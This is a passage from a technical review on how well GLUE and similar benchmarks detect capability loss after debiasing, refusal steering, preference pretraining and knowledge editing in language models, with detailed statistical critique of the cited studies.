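Scores on RTE can vary widely from run to run. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow found in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020) that some runs of the large version of BERT scored no better than always giving the more common answer. In those runs, the training signal faded before it reached the model's lower layers. Smaller early updates, or longer training at a lower learning rate, made the results much steadier. The smaller BERT did not have this problem, so a researcher can't assume that one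 model's variation applies to another.

Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.07 points on QQP, 0.16 on QNLI and 18.22 on the SuperGLUE version of RTE. (The paper calls these figures variances, but its formula gives a standard deviation.) The RTE runs averaged 69.6%, roughly the average if three runs scored 84% and two failed at 47%. In a utility check, one failed run for either the original or the modified model would hide any effect of the intervention.

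Individual predictions vary between seeds even when the score is stable. On QQP, two runs with different seeds disagreed on 4% of items, or about 1,600. A paired test on two fine-tuned models counts such changes as effects of the intervention, although many would have occurred without it.

The average over tasks also varies with the random seed. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) fine-tuned one unchanged model with two seeds, and the model's mean over seven GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks was 68.95 with one and 69.32 with the other. The 0.15-point fall in BERT's GLUE average after HEIMAT, described in section one, is less than half that difference. The models and tasks differ, but the fall looks like ordinary noise.

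Fine-tuning both the original and the altered model several times reduces the uncertainty that comes from training. If the standard deviation between RTE runs is two points, then with five runs of each model, the difference between the two means has a 95% margin of about 2.9 points from training variation alone. More runs would reduce this margin, but they wouldn't remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 277 items.

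### Testing several tasks

A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^4$, or 19%, over four independent tasks and 37% over nine. Some of these false alarms will look like improvements, a caution that applies to the gains on RTE and WNLI after debiasing in the next section. Wang and colleagues gave WNLI only 71 validation items, so a single answer changes the score by 1.4 points.

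*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* uses Holm's correction to account for running several tests. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

If a paper claims that no task lost more than the margin, every task has to pass. Adding tasks therefore makes a true claim harder to establish, without making a false one easier. If four independent tests each have 80% power, all four will pass only 41% of the time, even when the intervention did no damage.

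### Comparing methods at the same safety effect

An intervention that does nothing changes no answers and passes every non-inferiority test. Weak interventions have much the same advantage, so a table that ranks safety methods by utility can put the weakest ones at the top.

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. REINS steers a model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations into many separate features. The method suppresses features that support a harmful answer and strengthens those that support a refusal. The harmful requests in the test are disguised as plausible tasks. The utility tests are MMLU-Pro and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), and neither includes GLUE tasks. These are some of the results for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small open model.

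| Method | Harmful responses | Degenerate output | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 90.3% | 0.3% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Random features | 90.4% | 1.0% | 50.0% | 40.0% |
| Refusal-SAE | 65.0% | 19.0% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| CorrSteer-A | 43.7% | 20.3% | 46.3% | 42.0% |
| REINS | 26.3% | 2.7% | 45.4% | 35.1% |
| REINS-Gate | 26.7% | 2.3% | 49.9% | 40.0% |

Steering on random features caused no loss of utility, but it did not make the model safer. Ding and colleagues say that models changed with the rival methods kept their capabilities partly because the interventions were weak or unstable. This explanation favours their own method, but the table supports it. With Refusal-SAE, the model lost only two points on MMLU-Pro but still gave harmful responses to 65% of the requests.

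The table reports each method at only one strength, so it doesn't show that REINS has the better trade-off. A fairer test would be to weaken REINS until its rate of harmful responses also reached about 44%, and then compare its utility with CorrSteer-A's.

REINS-Gate applies the steering only to prompts that look risky. Ordinary users do get its near-perfect utility, but that result mostly reflects how rarely exam questions trigger the steering. A GLUE check would have the same limitation, since most film reviews and Quora questions wouldn't trigger it.

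Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024), in *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, compared two debiasing methods that retrain the model with two that only add instructions or examples to the prompt. To equalise the safety effect before measuring performance, they chose retrained models whose bias scores were within 0.005 of those achieved by prompting. They then tested the models on reading comprehension, entailment and working out what pronouns refer to. Retraining lowered performance more than prompting did. The eight models were very small, with at most 256 million parameters, so the finding may not hold for larger ones, but the procedure would work at any size.

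Two models that match on one bias measure may differ considerably on another. In the same experiments, bias scores taken directly from the model's word probabilities had a correlation of at most 0.25 with bias scores on practical tasks after fine-tuning. A researcher who matches models on safety effect should therefore check the match on a second measure before comparing utility.

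## What did GLUE show after debiasing and after training on human preferences?

Between 2021 and 2023, researchers used GLUE to test a range of debiased models and a few models trained to avoid offensive text. They usually fine-tuned each model on a task before scoring it on that task. The average GLUE score mostly changed by about a point or less, even for some models that had clearly become worse at predicting text. Fine-tuning may have repaired part of the damage before scoring, and including test items that debiasing barely affects may have made the remaining damage look smaller. All of these models are small by the standards of 2026.

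### Debiased BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2

The broadest comparison is by Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*. They used four methods to reduce gender bias in small versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a compact relative of BERT) and GPT-2 (a text generator OpenAI released in 2019).

- *Counterfactual data augmentation* (CDA) trains the model further on Wikipedia text, adding copies of sentences with "he" and "she" and similar words swapped.
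- *Dropout* also trains it further on Wikipedia, while randomly switching off more of its activations than usual.
- *SentenceDebias* finds the directions in which the model's representations shift when someone swaps the gendered words in a sentence, and subtracts them.
- *INLP* (Iterative Nullspace Projection) trains a classifier to detect gendered words from the representations, removes the information that the classifier used, and repeats the process.

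They then fine-tuned every model on each of the nine GLUE tasks three times and averaged the validation scores.

| Model | Original | CDA | Dropout | INLP | SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 77.74 | 77.52 | 76.28 | 76.76 | 77.81 |
| ALBERT | 79.10 | 78.08 | 73.44 | 79.82 | 78.46 |
| RoBERTa | 81.28 | 80.97 | 79.17 | 81.22 | 81.40 |
| GPT-2 | 73.01 | 74.21 | 73.16 | 73.06 | 72.63 |

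Twelve of the 16 debiased models scored within about a point of the original on GLUE, and six of the 16 improved. Meade and colleagues concluded that debiasing has little effect on a model's ability to learn the benchmark's tasks.

Some of the changes in average score come almost entirely from one task, WNLI. BERT's average fell by 0.99 points after INLP, but would have risen by 0.24 without WNLI. BERT's WNLI score dropped from 43.66 to 32.86, a difference of only about eight answers out of 71. We can learn very little about these models from WNLI anyway. The original RoBERTa and two of its debiased versions all averaged exactly 56.34 on it, probably because they gave the same answer to every item.

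The largest improvement, GPT-2's 1.20 points after CDA, came mostly from CoLA. It's also doubtful that CDA debiased this model. Meade and colleagues measured bias with StereoSet, in which a model chooses between a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped version of a sentence. A model with no preference would choose the stereotype 50% of the time. GPT-2 chose it 62.65% of the time before CDA and 64.02% after.

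### Models that became worse at language but not at GLUE

StereoSet also includes a nonsense version of each sentence, such as "our housekeeper is computer". The *language-modelling score* is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a meaningful version a higher probability than the nonsense one. After CDA, ALBERT's score fell from 89.77 to 77.11, so the nonsense version got the higher probability more than twice as often as before. Its GLUE average fell by only 1.02 points.

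GPT-2 showed a similar pattern after SentenceDebias. Its *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 30.2 to 65.5 on a sample of Wikipedia articles, while its GLUE average fell by 0.38 points.

This is a particular problem for debiasing, because a model can look less biased just by getting worse at language. A model that picked sentences at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50%. After CDA, ALBERT's stereotype score improved from 59.93 to 55.85, and its GLUE score fell by only one point. But its language-modelling score also fell, which makes it much less clear that the model's stereotypes had weakened.

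GLUE detected some of the damage. Dropout lowered ALBERT's language-modelling score about as much as CDA did, and with Dropout ALBERT's GLUE average fell by 5.66 points. Nearly all of that drop came from CoLA, which fell from 55.51 to 12.37, and RTE, which fell from 71.36 to 56.56. These scores are means of three runs, so one or two failed runs could account for part of the drop. SST-2, QNLI and QQP each changed by 0.3 points or less, so those three tasks alone would not have revealed the damage.

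### The relearning explanation

Meade and colleagues suggest two reasons why GLUE scores held up after debiasing. Debiasing may not have damaged the representations enough to matter, or fine-tuning may have helped the models relearn what debiasing removed. The second explanation is a conjecture they did not test. One could test it by fine-tuning the original and debiased models on 100 examples, then 1,000, then the full training set. If the debiased model scored lower than the original at first but matched it with more examples, relearning would be the likely explanation.

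An unchanged score would then show only that the debiased model can still learn the task. That is useful to know about BERT, which people normally fine-tune before using, but much less relevant to GPT-2, which people can use to write text without further training.

Relearning would also undermine the comparison between safety and utility. Meade and colleagues measured bias before fine-tuning and GLUE performance after it, so the two results come from models with different weights. If fine-tuning can restore a lost ability, it might also restore some of the bias, and neither measurement would detect it.

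### Training on preferences from the start

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models from scratch instead of altering a finished one. They used GPT-2's smallest architecture (124 million parameters) and trained on 3.3 billion tokens with six training objectives. One set of models was meant to avoid offensive text and another to avoid revealing personal data. Instead of human judges, a toxicity classifier scored sentences for the first set, and a detector of names, addresses and similar details scored them for the second.

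The six objectives differ in how they use those scores.

- *Conventional training* ignores them and learns to predict all the text.
- *Conditional training* puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence, then asks the finished model for "good" text.
- *Filtering* discards documents with poor scores.
- *Unlikelihood training* lowers the probability of the words in badly scored sentences.
- *Reward-weighted regression* gives more weight to well-scored sentences.
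- *Advantage-weighted regression* does the same after subtracting the score that the model expected.

They fine-tuned each model on eight GLUE tasks, leaving out WNLI, and reported test-set averages over three runs.

| Objective | Avoiding offensive text | Avoiding personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
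| Advantage-weighted | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 58.2 | 70.1 |

Conditional training did best overall. It cut the average toxicity score of the generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and its GLUE average was 0.7 points below that of conventional training. With three runs each, a gap this small could be due to chance. The much larger losses in the first column, under the two regression methods and unlikelihood training, are hard to explain by chance.

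Korbak and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size for each GLUE task using the conventionally trained model from the toxicity experiment, then reused those settings for every other model. This favoured conventional training and probably made some of the other models' drops in score look larger than they were. The reward-weighted model scored 56.4 on MNLI, while a network that started from random weights, with its own tuned settings, scored 57.8. Pretraining on 3.3 billion tokens should not leave a model worse off than no pretraining, so unsuitable settings probably explain part of the low score.

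The model given unlikelihood training to avoid offensive text averaged only 3.3 points below the conventional model on GLUE. Without fine-tuning, however, it was very inaccurate on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. Relearning during fine-tuning for GLUE could explain the difference, although the two tests also measure different skills.

### How much can fine-tuning teach by itself?

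The randomly initialized network is the most useful part of these experiments for judging GLUE as a utility check. It had not trained on any text before fine-tuning, so its scores show what a model of this size can learn from each GLUE training set alone.

| Task | Random starting weights | Reward-weighted | Conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 79.9 | 84.8 | 89.0 |
| QQP | 68.7 | 74.3 | 76.6 |
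| RTE | 51.8 | 51.9 | 59.3 |
| QNLI | 58.1 | 72.9 | 84.0 |
| CoLA | 11.3 | 12.7 | 33.8 |
| STS-B | 28.1 | 36.5 | 76.3 |

The two right-hand columns are for the models trained to avoid offensive text and their conventional counterpart.

If an intervention erased everything the conventional model had learned before fine-tuning, its SST-2 score would fall by only nine points, to about 80. Its QQP and RTE scores would each fall by about eight. For a small model like this one, the fall on RTE's validation split would be only modestly larger than the noise. Stronger models usually score higher on RTE, so they could lose more points.

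QNLI, CoLA and STS-B leave much more room to detect damage. On RTE and CoLA, the reward-weighted model lost nearly all the benefit of its earlier training. It lost most of the benefit on STS-B, but less than half on SST-2, QNLI and QQP. CoLA and STS-B are therefore good choices for a debiasing paper that fine-tunes before testing, since they have modest training sets and a large gap between the scores of a pretrained model and an untrained one.

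### Can small tasks avoid the problem?

Ungless, Rafferty and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Bias Mitigation Procedure Based on the Stereotype Content Model*, chose their GLUE tasks partly to limit the effect of fine-tuning. The stereotype content model is a psychological theory that people judge social groups by warmth and competence, and tend to see disfavoured groups as cold or incompetent. Ungless and colleagues trained BERT to weaken the association between these qualities and names common in particular ethnic groups. The training objective also penalised changes to the model's other representations, and this penalty had four times the weight of the debiasing term.

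They tested the model on MRPC, SST-2, STS-B, RTE and WNLI, following earlier work that chose these tasks for their small datasets. Four of the tasks do have small datasets, but SST-2 has a large training set. CoLA would have been a better choice than SST-2 because its training set is about an eighth of the size.

Using tasks with small training sets reduces relearning, but these tasks also tend to have small validation splits, which makes their scores noisier. Ungless and colleagues conclude that debiasing did not harm performance. On RTE, a gain or a fall would need to be roughly five points to be meaningful. On WNLI, at least six answers must change, all for the better, to reach the usual 5% threshold in a paired test, which means a gain of at least 8.5 points.

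Apparent gains on these tasks are common. In Meade and colleagues' experiments, CDA raised BERT's RTE score from 63.54 to 66.31, and ALBERT gained 8.9 points on WNLI after Dropout even though its CoLA score collapsed. Neither gain is good evidence that debiasing improved the model.

### LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM

In *A Trip Towards Fairness* (2023), Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues debiased the larger models LLaMA and OPT, both from Meta, and BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration. They trained less than 0.5% of each model's weights on sentences in which people had changed the demographic references, such as "women like shopping" rewritten as "men like shopping". The models they tested on GLUE had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters.

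They report the median of five runs on each of eight GLUE tasks and conclude that debiasing does not itself reduce performance, but the results are less uniform than that conclusion suggests.

| Family | Comparisons | Scores that rose | Scores that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (one size) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| OPT (four sizes) | 32 | 29 | 3 |
| BLOOM (four sizes) | 32 | 1 | 31 |

After debiasing, BLOOM's scores fell in 31 of 32 comparisons. Comparisons within a model family aren't independent, but the pattern is still clear. Its QQP score fell by between 0.8 and 1.9 points at every model size, and QQP has enough validation items that sampling error is unlikely to explain falls of that size. Yet Ranaldi and colleagues found that debiasing had no effect on BLOOM's bias.

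OPT's gains are weaker evidence than they look. Before debiasing, the four OPT models scored 51–56% on SST-2 and 50–54% on QNLI, close to guessing, so they could hardly have got worse on either task. Those baselines are also surprisingly low, because the same models scored 81–87% on MNLI, a harder task, and the untrained network in the previous experiments reached 79.9 on SST-2 after fine-tuning. Something probably went wrong in training or scoring.

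GLUE and perplexity also gave different results for LLaMA, whose GLUE scores changed little on average while its perplexity rose from 153 to 244. The perplexity figures seem to come from StereoSet's sentences, many of which are stereotyped, so part of the rise may be an intended effect of debiasing.

### Damage diluted by unaffected items

Even if fine-tuning repaired nothing, damage might not show up in a GLUE average because most film reviews and Quora questions have nothing to do with gender. A model that had become worse at sentences about women might still answer most of the items correctly.

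If a share $w$ of the items is affected, and accuracy on those items changes by $\Delta_{\text{affected}}$ while the rest stay the same, the change in the overall score is

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = w\,\Delta_{\text{affected}}$$

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2023), in *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models*, tested for this dilution. They picked out the items in each GLUE validation split that contained words from lists of female words, male words and occupations. They then fine-tuned BERT on the full training sets, with and without debiasing, and compared scores on each group of items and on the whole split. They tested three debiasing methods: CDA, Dropout and *context debiasing*, which trains the model to separate gender from its representations of stereotyped words.

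| Task | Items with a female word | CDA, all items | CDA, female-word items | Context, all items | Context, female-word items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 113 of 277 | −1.16 | −1.21 | −0.43 | −0.65 |
| SST-2 | 187 of 872 | −0.11 | −0.81 | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| QNLI | 2,149 of 5,463 | −1.13 | −1.42 | +0.25 | −0.19 |
| QQP | 7,415 of 40,430 | −0.21 | −0.69 | +0.14 | −0.12 |

In all 27 combinations of method and task, the result was worse on items with female words than overall. With context debiasing, performance on SST-2, QNLI and QQP improved slightly overall but fell slightly on those items.

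The differences are small, though, with the female-word result worse by an average of 0.4 points across the 27 combinations. The loss of 0.81 points on SST-2 is one or two answers out of 187, well within the noise. The QQP loss under CDA is more convincing because it comes from 7,415 items. If 4% of the answers changed, as between two seeds in the RoBERTa experiment in section five, the standard error would be about 0.23 points, and the loss is three times that. The consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than most of the individual numbers, even though the 27 results share one model and many of the same items.

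Kaneko and colleagues also varied the strength of CDA by swapping the gendered words in 0% to 100% of the training items, in steps of 10%. On QQP, MNLI and QNLI, the losses on the selected items grew as the proportion rose. The overall losses on QQP and MNLI went up and down without a clear trend. Noise would be unlikely to produce a steady increase on the selected items in all three tasks, so that increase is probably the strongest support for their objection.

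The male word list probably selected many items that don't mention a man. It matched 269 of the 277 RTE items, 5,371 of the 5,463 QNLI items and 79% of the film-review sentences in SST-2. The search may have matched letters inside longer words, such as the "he" in "the". The male-word results for RTE and QNLI come from nearly the whole validation split, so they can't show much about dilution.

The QNLI result after context debiasing also looks odd. The score rose by 0.25 points overall but fell by 0.06 on the male-word items. Both figures can be right only if the model answered about 17 more of the other 92 items correctly than before, an improvement of 18 points. This could be due to chance or an error, but debiasing is an unlikely cause.

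### Do the selected items answer the same question?

A score on the full validation split estimates how much debiasing affects performance on text like the dataset's, most of which may have little to do with gender, while a score on the selected items estimates the effect on text that the method acts on. Someone who uses the model to sort film reviews might care mostly about the full-split score, but a reader who wants to know whether debiasing is harmless needs both.

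A lower score on gendered items can mean that debiasing worked. A model might get some items right by assuming that a nurse is a woman, and removing that assumption would lower its score. But CDA can also remove useful knowledge. Kaneko and colleagues point out that it turns "She gets pregnant" into "He gets pregnant". A researcher can't tell these two kinds of loss apart from the scores alone, and would have to read the items that the debiased model newly gets wrong.

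If the damage is confined to the selected items, it is easier to detect by looking at those items alone. The measured effect grows by a factor of $1/w$, while the noise grows only by $1/\sqrt{w}$ because there are fewer items, so the ratio of effect to noise rises by a factor of $1/\sqrt{w}$. For female-word items, this factor is about 2.2 on SST-2 and 2.3 on QQP. A researcher can do this by sorting the model's existing answers, without running it again.

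The objection still applies to recent work. HEIMAT, the 2026 debiasing method in section one, lowered BERT's GLUE average by 0.15 points, a figure that covers all the items in all nine tasks. Items with female words make up about 30% of a GLUE task on average. If the whole loss fell on those items, their score would drop by about half a point, so averaging over all items could understate a small loss but not hide a large one.

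The 2025 gender-bias study that used only SST-2 has a bigger problem, because the female list matches only 21% of that task's items. A five-point loss on those items would lower the overall score by about 1.1 points, which is hard to detect with 872 items. The study could therefore have missed a drop in accuracy on the sentences its debiasing was most likely to affect.

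## What do GLUE tasks show after a model's knowledge is edited or removed?

Researchers who edit a model usually test it directly from a prompt, without first fine-tuning it, so the model can't relearn what the edits damaged. A few thousand edits have often reduced scores on tasks such as RTE and SST-2 to zero, whereas debiasing mostly changed GLUE averages by about a point.

Most edits in these experiments replaced one fact with another, but a researcher could use the same kind of update to remove a fact by replacing it with something harmless.

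### How an edit changes a weight matrix

A locate-and-edit method treats part of the model as a lookup table. Each layer multiplies some of its activations by a weight matrix $W$. For the prompt "The latest Olympics was held in", the activations at the end of the subject ("The latest Olympics") act as a *key*, $k$, and the output $Wk$ as the *value* stored under that key. The method finds a value that would lead the model to answer "Paris", then changes $W$ so that the key produces that value.

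Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, set out the calculation for MEMIT, a widely used method that inserts many facts at once. Let $K_1$ hold the keys of the new facts, $V_1$ the values they should produce, and $K_0$ the keys of everything that should stay the same. The editor looks for the change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - WK_0\|^2$$

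The first term is large if the new facts don't take hold, and the second is large if other outputs change. The solution is

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

Nobody can list all the knowledge a model should keep, so the editor estimates $K_0K_0^\top$ from sample text. For GPT-2 XL, Jiang and colleagues used 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. MEMIT also spreads the change over several neighbouring layers, while ROME, an older method, writes one fact at a time into a single layer.

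### Why many edits disturb unrelated inputs

Suppose the editor inserts one fact with key $k_1$. Write $r$ for the gap between the value it should have and the value it has now, and $C$ for the matrix that the formula inverts. For an unrelated input with key $k$, the output of the layer changes by

$$\Delta k = r\,(k_1^\top C^{-1} k)$$

The part in brackets is a single number that measures how much the two keys overlap. Unless it is exactly zero, the unrelated input also receives a small amount of the correction $r$. This is usually harmless after one edit, but the amounts add up over thousands of edits.

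Later edits also start from weights that earlier edits have shifted. Jiang and colleagues found that this made the damage much worse, and their method, NSE, calculates the target values from the original weights instead. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with NSE, the model still preferred the correct answer on 87.66% of neighbouring facts, compared with 76.60% when they left this step out. However, the edits carried over to reworded prompts less often with this step, at 78.42% of the time compared with 91.18% without it.

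*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (January 2026) found that 10,000 MEMIT edits increased the size (L2 norm) of a weight matrix in one layer of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from 106 to 20,947. The researchers argue that the direction of the change matters as well as its size. A standard decomposition splits a weight matrix into input-output mappings and ranks them by strength. Performance fell sharply when the researchers added random noise to the strongest groups of mappings in Llama 3 8B, but barely changed when they added the same amount to the weakest groups.

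They also rebuilt the matrices from only the strongest mappings, which together make up 5% of the total strength, and report that the model recovered 62.6% of its original performance on four GLUE tasks. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a model that scores 80% on a balanced two-label task would keep 62.5% of that score by guessing. The noise experiment is better evidence because it compares groups of mappings under the same conditions.

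### The first warnings

In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested four editing methods on three models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used eight tasks: RTE, SST-2, school mathematics, two kinds of question answering, dialogue, summarization, and picking out names in text. The models wrote their answers with no worked examples in the prompt. For RTE, they had to answer "True or False?" to the claim that one sentence entails the other.

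Performance fluctuated from one edit to the next but trended downwards as edits accumulated. The sharpest drop came from KN, a method that finds and changes individual neurons linked to a fact. A single KN edit changed less than 1% of the weights but reduced Llama 1 7B's scores to nearly zero on all eight tasks.

Gu and colleagues attribute the damage to overfitting to the edited facts, but their measurements mainly show that the weights changed a lot. After one ROME edit to GPT-2 XL, 20% of the entries in the edited matrix had changed by more than 7.7%, and after 15 edits this had risen to 73%. Their remedy, RECT, applies an edit only to the 40% of entries it would change most in relative terms. RECT preserved most abilities better than unrestricted editing, though Gu and colleagues note that sentiment analysis remained a problem and that they had not tried RECT on long series of edits.

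*The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024) looked for single edits that break a model. Yang, Sun and colleagues used ROME to insert each fact from CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, into a separate copy of GPT-J, then measured each copy's perplexity. A few edits made perplexity extremely high. The 30 worst models did little better than guessing on two multiple-choice tests and very badly at predicting the last word of a passage. No single edit from ZsRE, another common dataset, had this effect.

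In one example with GPT-2 XL, an edit changed the maker of Motion, an Apple product, to Microsoft. Perplexity rose to 6,275, and accuracy on PIQA, a two-option test of physical common sense, was 55%. After a different edit, which changed Vanderbilt University's location to Toronto, perplexity was 68 and PIQA accuracy was 71%. Researchers usually check for side effects of an edit by testing whether the model's answer to an unrelated prompt stays the same. The model with the Microsoft edit passed that check with a score of 1, while the less damaged model with the Vanderbilt edit failed with a score of 0.

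Yang and colleagues propose perplexity as a quick warning sign, since running a full set of benchmarks after every edit would take too long. They compared perplexity with benchmark scores in 23 versions of each of three models and found strong rank correlations. The versions ranged from nearly undamaged to a perplexity of around 50,000, so the correlations mostly show that perplexity can identify a badly damaged model. None of their tests came from GLUE, but a researcher who runs GLUE tasks during a long series of edits could also check perplexity on 50 sentences with almost no extra computation.

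### What does a score of zero mean?

Jiang and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 and tested it on RTE, SST-2 and four other tasks. Performance fell to 0 after about 1,000 to 2,000 edits with the editing methods ROME and MEMIT, but stayed close to the original throughout with a third method, NSE.

A score of 0 on RTE could be the accuracy of a model whose written answers contain no label, or the F1 score of a model that always gives the "no" label. It can't be accuracy under forced choice, because even a useless model would get about half the items right.

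The first explanation is the most likely, judging by the text that edited models write. Jiang and colleagues applied 2,000 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and then asked it where a band came from. The model produced a long string of words such as "Antarctica", "Munich" and "City". In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made 10,000 edits to several models and got only empty replies or random characters, which they call the "muting effect".

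Li and colleagues' results for GPT-2 XL show how much a score of zero depends on the format of the answer. The unedited model scored 21% on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25%, so it showed no measurable ability before editing. After 50 edits with a method called PMET, it scored 0, which shows only that it had stopped giving usable answers.

Editing metrics can also make a broken model look successfully edited. According to the spectral study, after 10,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, the edit success rate was 62.3% on CounterFact but 0.08% on ZsRE. CounterFact counts an edit as successful if the model assigns the new answer a higher probability than the old one, which happens about half the time even in a broken model. For an edit to succeed on ZsRE, the new answer has to be the model's top choice.

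### How many edits does it take?

| Editing method | Model | Facts per update | Scores reach about zero | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KN | Llama 1 7B | 1 | After 1 edit | Gu and colleagues |
| ROME | Llama 2 7B | 1 | Between 50 and 100 edits | Li and colleagues |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 7B | 1 | Between 100 and 500 edits | Li and colleagues |
| ROME, MEMIT | Llama 3 8B | 100 | After 1,000–2,000 edits | Jiang and colleagues |
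| MEMIT, RECT | Llama 3 8B | 100 | After 3,000 edits | Spectral study |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 100 | After 8,000 edits | Spectral study |

The edit counts aren't directly comparable across rows. In the last three rows, 1,000 edits means only ten changes to the weights, because each change inserts 100 facts. Jiang and colleagues found that MEMIT did more damage when they split the same 2,000 edits into smaller batches, which required more changes to the weights. The first three rows also come from different tests than the others, and only the KN result includes RTE and SST-2.

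The choice of facts matters too. In *HiEdit* (April 2026), Wang and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B began to lose general knowledge after about 5,000 of 20,000 edits with existing methods. Those edits came from ZsRE, and for some methods they seem to damage a model less than edits from CounterFact. The paper's own method, HiEdit, is trained with a reward for leaving layers unchanged. It changes half as many layers per edit as RLEdit, the method it builds on, and improves on RLEdit's performance by 8.48% on average.

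RECT, the method from Gu and colleagues, did not prevent collapse over a long series of edits. The spectral study addresses this problem with REVIVE, a filter that works with any of the editing methods. Before each update is applied, REVIVE removes every component of it that would affect the strongest mappings in the weight matrix. With this filter, edited versions of Llama 3 8B kept an average of 86.34% of their original performance after 10,000 edits.

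REVIVE clearly prevents collapse, but it doesn't prevent all damage. On a two-label task where the original model scored 80%, keeping 86.34% of the score would mean scoring 69%. That 11-point loss is small compared with rival methods' drop to zero, but it is more than a third of the model's advantage over guessing.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from protecting particular mappings, because the filter also made the updates much smaller. After 10,000 edits, the GPT-J weight matrix had a norm of 163 with the filter and 20,947 without it. In an experiment with 2,000 MEMIT edits in 20 rounds, GLUE scores started to fall quickly after round 10, but the strongest part of the matrix as a whole did not change sharply until about round 15. This timing fits a gradual build-up of damage better than a sudden break in the protected part.

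### How MMLU became a "GLUE task"

Jiang and colleagues used the six-task list from section one, which wrongly includes MMLU as a GLUE task. The task listed as "NLI" must be MNLI, since they cite the paper that introduced MNLI.

Their paper appeared in October 2024, the same month as *AlphaEdit*, and the two papers share several authors, including Houcheng Jiang and Junfeng Fang, so the list probably started with this research group. Earlier that year, Gu and colleagues had tested edited models on a different set of tasks. They presented RTE and SST-2 as tests of inference and sentiment, not as parts of GLUE.

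The spectral study repeats the list and shows one way it could have spread. The study used the published code for both AlphaEdit and NSE. Researchers who want to compare a new method with these two have good reason to reuse their tests, and when they do, they copy the label too.

The mistake makes little difference when every score falls to zero. It matters more when scores change only slightly, because an average over these six tasks isn't a GLUE average and can't be compared with the GLUE averages in debiasing papers. MMLU also tests factual knowledge far more directly than the GLUE tasks do. If editing damaged stored facts but didn't affect the model's ability to compare sentences, the MMLU score might be the only one of the six to fall, and the average would fall by only a sixth as much.

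### Do all abilities fail together?

A GLUE score can indicate damage to a model's other abilities only if the damage is general. Li and colleagues tested this most directly, although they used no GLUE tasks. They concluded that editing affects a model's abilities roughly equally. Their figures, shown here as percentages, only partly support this conclusion.

| Model and edits | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CommonsenseQA |
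|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unedited | 45.9 | 14.4 | 40.0 | 59.2 |
| ROME, 20 edits | 44.2 | 14.9 | 38.2 | 56.3 |
| ROME, 50 edits | 27.0 | 4.2 | 28.4 | 20.3 |
| ROME, 100 edits | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT, 100 edits | 44.3 | 9.9 | 37.7 | 53.7 |
| Mistral 7B, unedited | 62.3 | 40.0 | 56.7 | 69.5 |
| PMET, 10 edits | 62.0 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 37.9 |
| PMET, 20 edits | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and CommonsenseQA asks five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

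A few edits usually change none of the abilities, and enough edits destroy all of them. Between those extremes, some abilities decline more than others. After 50 ROME edits, Llama 2 kept 71% of its BBH score, 59% of its MMLU score, 34% of its CommonsenseQA score and 29% of its GSM8K score.

Part of that unevenness comes from guessing, which would give 25% on MMLU and 20% on CommonsenseQA. The model had therefore lost nearly all its measurable ability on both, even though one score looks much better than the other. It still picked an option, and its written answers were still readable. By 100 edits it had mostly stopped giving valid answers, and its scores fell below the guessing level. On a two-label GLUE task, a model that had lost its ability but still picked an option would score about 50%.

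After 100 edits with MEMIT, Llama 2 had lost 1.6 points on MMLU but nearly a third of its GSM8K score. It solved about 130 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, down from about 190, which is too large a fall to be due to chance. In one problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second and 30% fewer in its third than in its second, and the model has to give the total. The original model correctly answered 366. The edited model worked out 180 for the second month and 126 for the third, then gave 126 as its answer without adding up the months. Neither RTE nor SST-2 requires a model to keep track of a calculation.

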